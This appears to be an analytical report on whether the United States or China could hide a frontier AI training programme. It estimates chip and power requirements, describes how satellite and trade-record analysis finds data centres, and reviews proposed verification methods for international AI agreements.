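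Li argues that the wartime project succeeded by concentrating on a single breakthrough in secret, whereas AI improves through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power, which no country can monopolise. Li also predicted that the mission would struggle with unstable funding, a shortage of electricity, and getting agencies, universities and companies to share their data. The funding prediction looked sound by April, when the administration again proposed to cut the Office of Science.

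Li described the mission much as American officials do, and did not treat it as a cover for a secret AGI project. But the article appeared in English on a website for foreign readers, so it may not reflect what the institute tells the Chinese government. Li also wrongly claims that Trump acknowledged in the order that American science was lagging behind China's. The order does not mention China, though Li may well be right that competition with China was the main reason for its urgency.

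In October, the business outlet Caixin published a Chinese version of Tooze's column, which criticises the comparison.

A more suspicious analyst in Beijing who took the American government's term "Super Intelligence" literally might still conclude from accurate facts that the United States has an open military programme to build it. The Energy Department is paying for what it calls "Super Intelligence", and the Genesis Mission includes work on nuclear weapons. The head of American intelligence leads a Super Intelligence Force. American forces have used commercial AI in two military campaigns.

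Knowing the American vocabulary would remove much of the alarm. Knowing that the Energy Department publicly ranks Lux and rents out half of it would also help. The analyst could fairly answer that a public programme does not rule out a hidden one alongside it. The warning about encryption also gives Beijing a practical reason to worry. If the United States knows how to break codes that China still uses, China may be exposed whether or not AI played a part in the discovery.

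## Could either country hide a frontier AI programme?

Satellite photographs ended the missile-gap scare because launchers are large and easy to count. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". That is true of a model, which is a computer file, but the chips that train a frontier model fill buildings and can use as much electricity as a city. How well a country could hide an AI programme depends largely on how many of these chips it needs.

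### How big is a training run?

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and spends 40 per cent of that capacity on useful work, does about 3.5×10²¹ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Finishing a run the size of Grok 4's in that time would take about 145,000 such chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and network, they would use about 200 megawatts, compared with about 800 for the city of San Diego.

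Newer chips reduce these numbers. A chip works faster when it calculates less precisely, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. On that measure, an Nvidia H100 does about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s each and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about three-quarters of an H100.

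The leading American developers do not publish the size of their latest runs. Before Grok 4, the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take about 5×10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as the example. The power figures below for current chips come from Epoch AI's estimates for two sites, Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger. All the figures assume 100 days at 40 per cent use.

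| Chip | Run of 5×10²⁶ operations | Run of 5×10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Example chip (10¹⁵ operations a second) | 145,000 chips, 200 MW | 1.45 million chips, 2,000 MW |
| Nvidia B200 or B300 | 29,000 chips, 60 MW | 290,000 chips, 600 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 96,000 chips, 150 MW | 960,000 chips, 1,500 MW |

Cooling would typically add 20 to 40 per cent to the power. Huawei's chips may also achieve less than 40 per cent in practice, which would raise the numbers in the bottom row.

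The larger run would take the equivalent of about 730,000 H100s, which is more than a third of China's estimated AI compute but only about 5 per cent of America's. Huawei had sold only about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, fewer than the run would need if it used only those chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 600-megawatt site with Nvidia chips would cost about $23 billion.

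### What a large site shows to outsiders

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment is usually the clearest sign of an AI data centre. Analysts look for rows of large fans on the roof or beside the building. They also look for backup diesel generators and a substation, where the power lines arrive. Chinese substations are often indoors, but the cables leading out of them are still visible. A warehouse may have one of these features but rarely has all three.

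Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much analysts can learn about a Chinese site in this way. Workers began clearing land in October 2023 after an official ceremony. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and coloured ghosts around its cooling fans in a satellite image showed they were turning. In March 2026 water vapour rose from that building while a crane still stood over another. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside. One zone of the campus had almost identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips.

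Epoch AI's analysts estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units and fans, calculating how much heat they can remove, and working out how much computing equipment would produce that heat. They then estimate the number of chips from records of what the owner has probably bought. At a Google building in Omaha, their calculation almost exactly matched the cooling capacity stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, before they found the error.

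Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. If the estimate is 200 megawatts, the true value is probably between 140 and 280. Estimates of compute are less certain because analysts cannot see the chips. The estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Investigators can also trace chips before they reach a building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, although the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

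Staffing can reveal a project too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers who matter for frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands. If several hundred of them left their jobs or stopped publishing at about the same time, colleagues would notice. This clue may become less useful as AI does more of the research, because a project could then manage with fewer people.

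### How much has Epoch AI found?

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the group's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. As of September, the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946.

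Most of the missing compute is probably not secret. Epoch AI's database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will eventually use at least 100 megawatts, so it leaves out many smaller and older ones. A data centre that it might not list could now do what was a frontier run in 2025, because Nvidia's current chips could do a run the size of Grok 4's on about 60 megawatts.

Epoch AI's database covers China less thoroughly than the United States. Most of the sites are American, and Epoch AI relies heavily on building and air-quality permits, which many American local governments put online. It uses a lower size threshold for sites abroad to compensate. Cottier and Bye describe a broad search of China's main data-centre hubs that found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one in Ulanqab and one in Wuhu.

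If that search missed nothing important, no single Chinese site could complete a run of 5×10²⁷ operations in a reasonable time. Horinger would need about 900 days, while Colossus 2 would need about 65. A search of known hubs could miss a site elsewhere, but government intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI and can search more widely.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts, if the owner is not trying to hide them. In one test, a computer program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

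The smaller run in the table needs about 73,000 H100-equivalents, which falls within this uncertain range. The larger run needs ten times as many, well above it. These limits are approximate, since the figure of 10,000 comes from a single piece of open research.

### What remains hard to see

Research on better algorithms needs little equipment at first. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers used less compute than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. No known method can reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the effects of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. A team that wanted to be confident in its ideas would eventually need a larger, more visible cluster.

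A government could also train a model secretly in an ordinary commercial data centre whose owner, power supply and chip purchases were all public, because cloud companies often keep secret who uses a particular data centre. Satellite images wouldn't show that one of the customers was a government. Invoices, contracts and employees would be better sources.

Splitting a run between several sites would make each site smaller, but the project would still need about the same number of chips and total power. Analysts would have to recognise that the sites were working together. China has announced a data network linking computing in 40 cities, but a map of its cables can't show whether they are carrying data for a training run or a bank's records. Sending data over long distances slows training, and researchers are working on methods that need less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten expect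 such methods to make detection harder.

Physical signs are least useful for finding out how someone uses a finished model. Running a model takes far less equipment than training it, and the same model on the same chips can summarise medical papers or choose military targets.

### Do faster efficiency gains make physical signs less useful?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published unusually detailed information about the company's progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the figures for METR, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

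People often take this as a gain in efficiency, but loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, which would show up as more chips and power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks better use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of available compute almost at once. If so, the rapid fall is partly a one-off. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test used little data, all from OpenAI's own code.

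Training efficiency had been improving for years before this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If these gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute used in 2019 for the same result. The experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, so the gains for large models could differ.

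Such gains make physical signs less informative about whether someone has reached a fixed level of ability. If efficiency rose tenfold, a model that now takes 600 megawatts to train would take 60, and a site that analysts had dismissed as too small might be large enough. The minimum size for including a site on a list of suspicious sites therefore needs to fall as methods improve.

Physical signs remain better evidence about whether a secret programme has overtaken the leading companies. Those companies become more efficient too, and they can use the savings to train stronger models on all the chips they have. To overtake them, a small hidden site would need a method they had not found. That is possible, but it assumes much more than the existence of a secret data centre. Good ideas also tend to spread through published papers, spies and researchers changing jobs.

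Satellites cannot measure loss. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss, and slow down at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Rivals would have to trust the published figures or test the models themselves. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. This gap is serious because, by Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

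### What could inspectors check?

Researchers have proposed many ways for countries to check that others are keeping an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed review of how these methods might work together. It considers rules on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what its owners claimed, that known data centres were doing no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres existed.

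Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate "layers" of verification, with satellite images and public information as weaker supplements.

| Method | What it could detect | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Chips that both sides trust | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
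| Devices that read data passing between chips | Undeclared work on a known cluster | Jointly vetted devices inside the data centre | Needs development, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power sensors and repeat calculations | Computing that the owner's records do not explain | Sensors on site and a trusted cluster to repeat part of the work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret sites and false declarations | Safe ways for staff to report | Could start soon, but depends on staff loyalty |
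| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Permission to question staff | Could start soon, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | No cooperation needed | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | No cooperation needed | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, and think each of the six layers could eventually be enough to verify an agreement on its own. But owners could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have built and tested much better versions. For now, the methods that depend on people are the most practical.

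Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. This weakness matters especially for secret programmes, because even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would miss undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory is more practical, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three make the fast memory those processors need. Chips already in circulation would be harder to track.

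A 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is one of the eight. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it combines inspections of data centres and chip factories with cameras, sensors, satellite images, power records and whistleblowers. These methods would need different kinds of access. A government can order satellite images of another country without that country's permission, but it needs the country's cooperation to see electricity records or enter a factory.

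Scher has worked on two of the other proposals. A 2025 review, written with Lisa Thiergart, lists up to a hundred possible measures. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather AI chips into monitored buildings and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth the size of the smaller run in the calculation above. Such a low limit takes account of the possibility that training will become more efficient, but it would also require inspectors to find much smaller clusters. Two of the other proposals ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations and require a licence for those above 10²⁵. The higher limit would be easier to enforce, but a licensed developer could still do a run the size of Grok 4's.

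In 2026 Scher catalogued 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on research, an even harder task. For secret projects, Scher gives the highest priority to whistleblowers, with rewards and offers of asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial fraud has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence gathering and interviews come next, followed by international search warrants. The treaty banning chemical weapons already lets countries request inspections of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so. AI could check a laboratory's code for banned research without showing the code to foreign inspectors, provided both sides trusted the AI.

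The United States and China have not agreed to any of these inspections. Each depends on methods that don't need the other's cooperation, such as satellites, trade records and spies, and on people who decide to talk.

### Which programmes could stay hidden?

Either country would find it very hard to hide a project that trained models as large as the newest American ones. A Chinese project would need so many chips that known companies would probably run short. An American project could get chips more easily, but it would need a huge building and power supply, which journalists and analysts in the US already look for. Neither country could be sure of hiding the site from the other's satellites during the roughly two years it takes to build.

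A failed search for such a site is much better evidence than official silence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the site exists, and an 80 per cent chance that a search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the site exists falls to about 1 per cent. If the search were for a much smaller project and had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, finding nothing would lower the probability only from 5 to 4.5 per cent. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that there is no secret project on the largest scale, but they cannot rule out a modest one or a small team with a new idea.

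**Unreleased models at known laboratories** are easy to hide for months. Outsiders can estimate a company's compute, which limits what it could have trained, but they can't see the models it did train. The best information comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's loss figures, for example, included an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Chinese laboratories could publish similar figures, but a rival would still have to decide whether to believe them.

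**Military use of a commercial model** is the easiest to hide, because it may need only a few ordinary servers. Monitoring large clusters, as proposed, would miss many such uses, so the main evidence will probably still come from documents, captured equipment and insiders.

A country can hide **a chip-making effort** while it is still research. The Shenzhen lithography prototype, for example, stayed secret for most of 2025. Mass production is harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. If a Chinese effort succeeded, its chips would also soon be in data centres, and foreign engineers could eventually get hold of one and take it apart.
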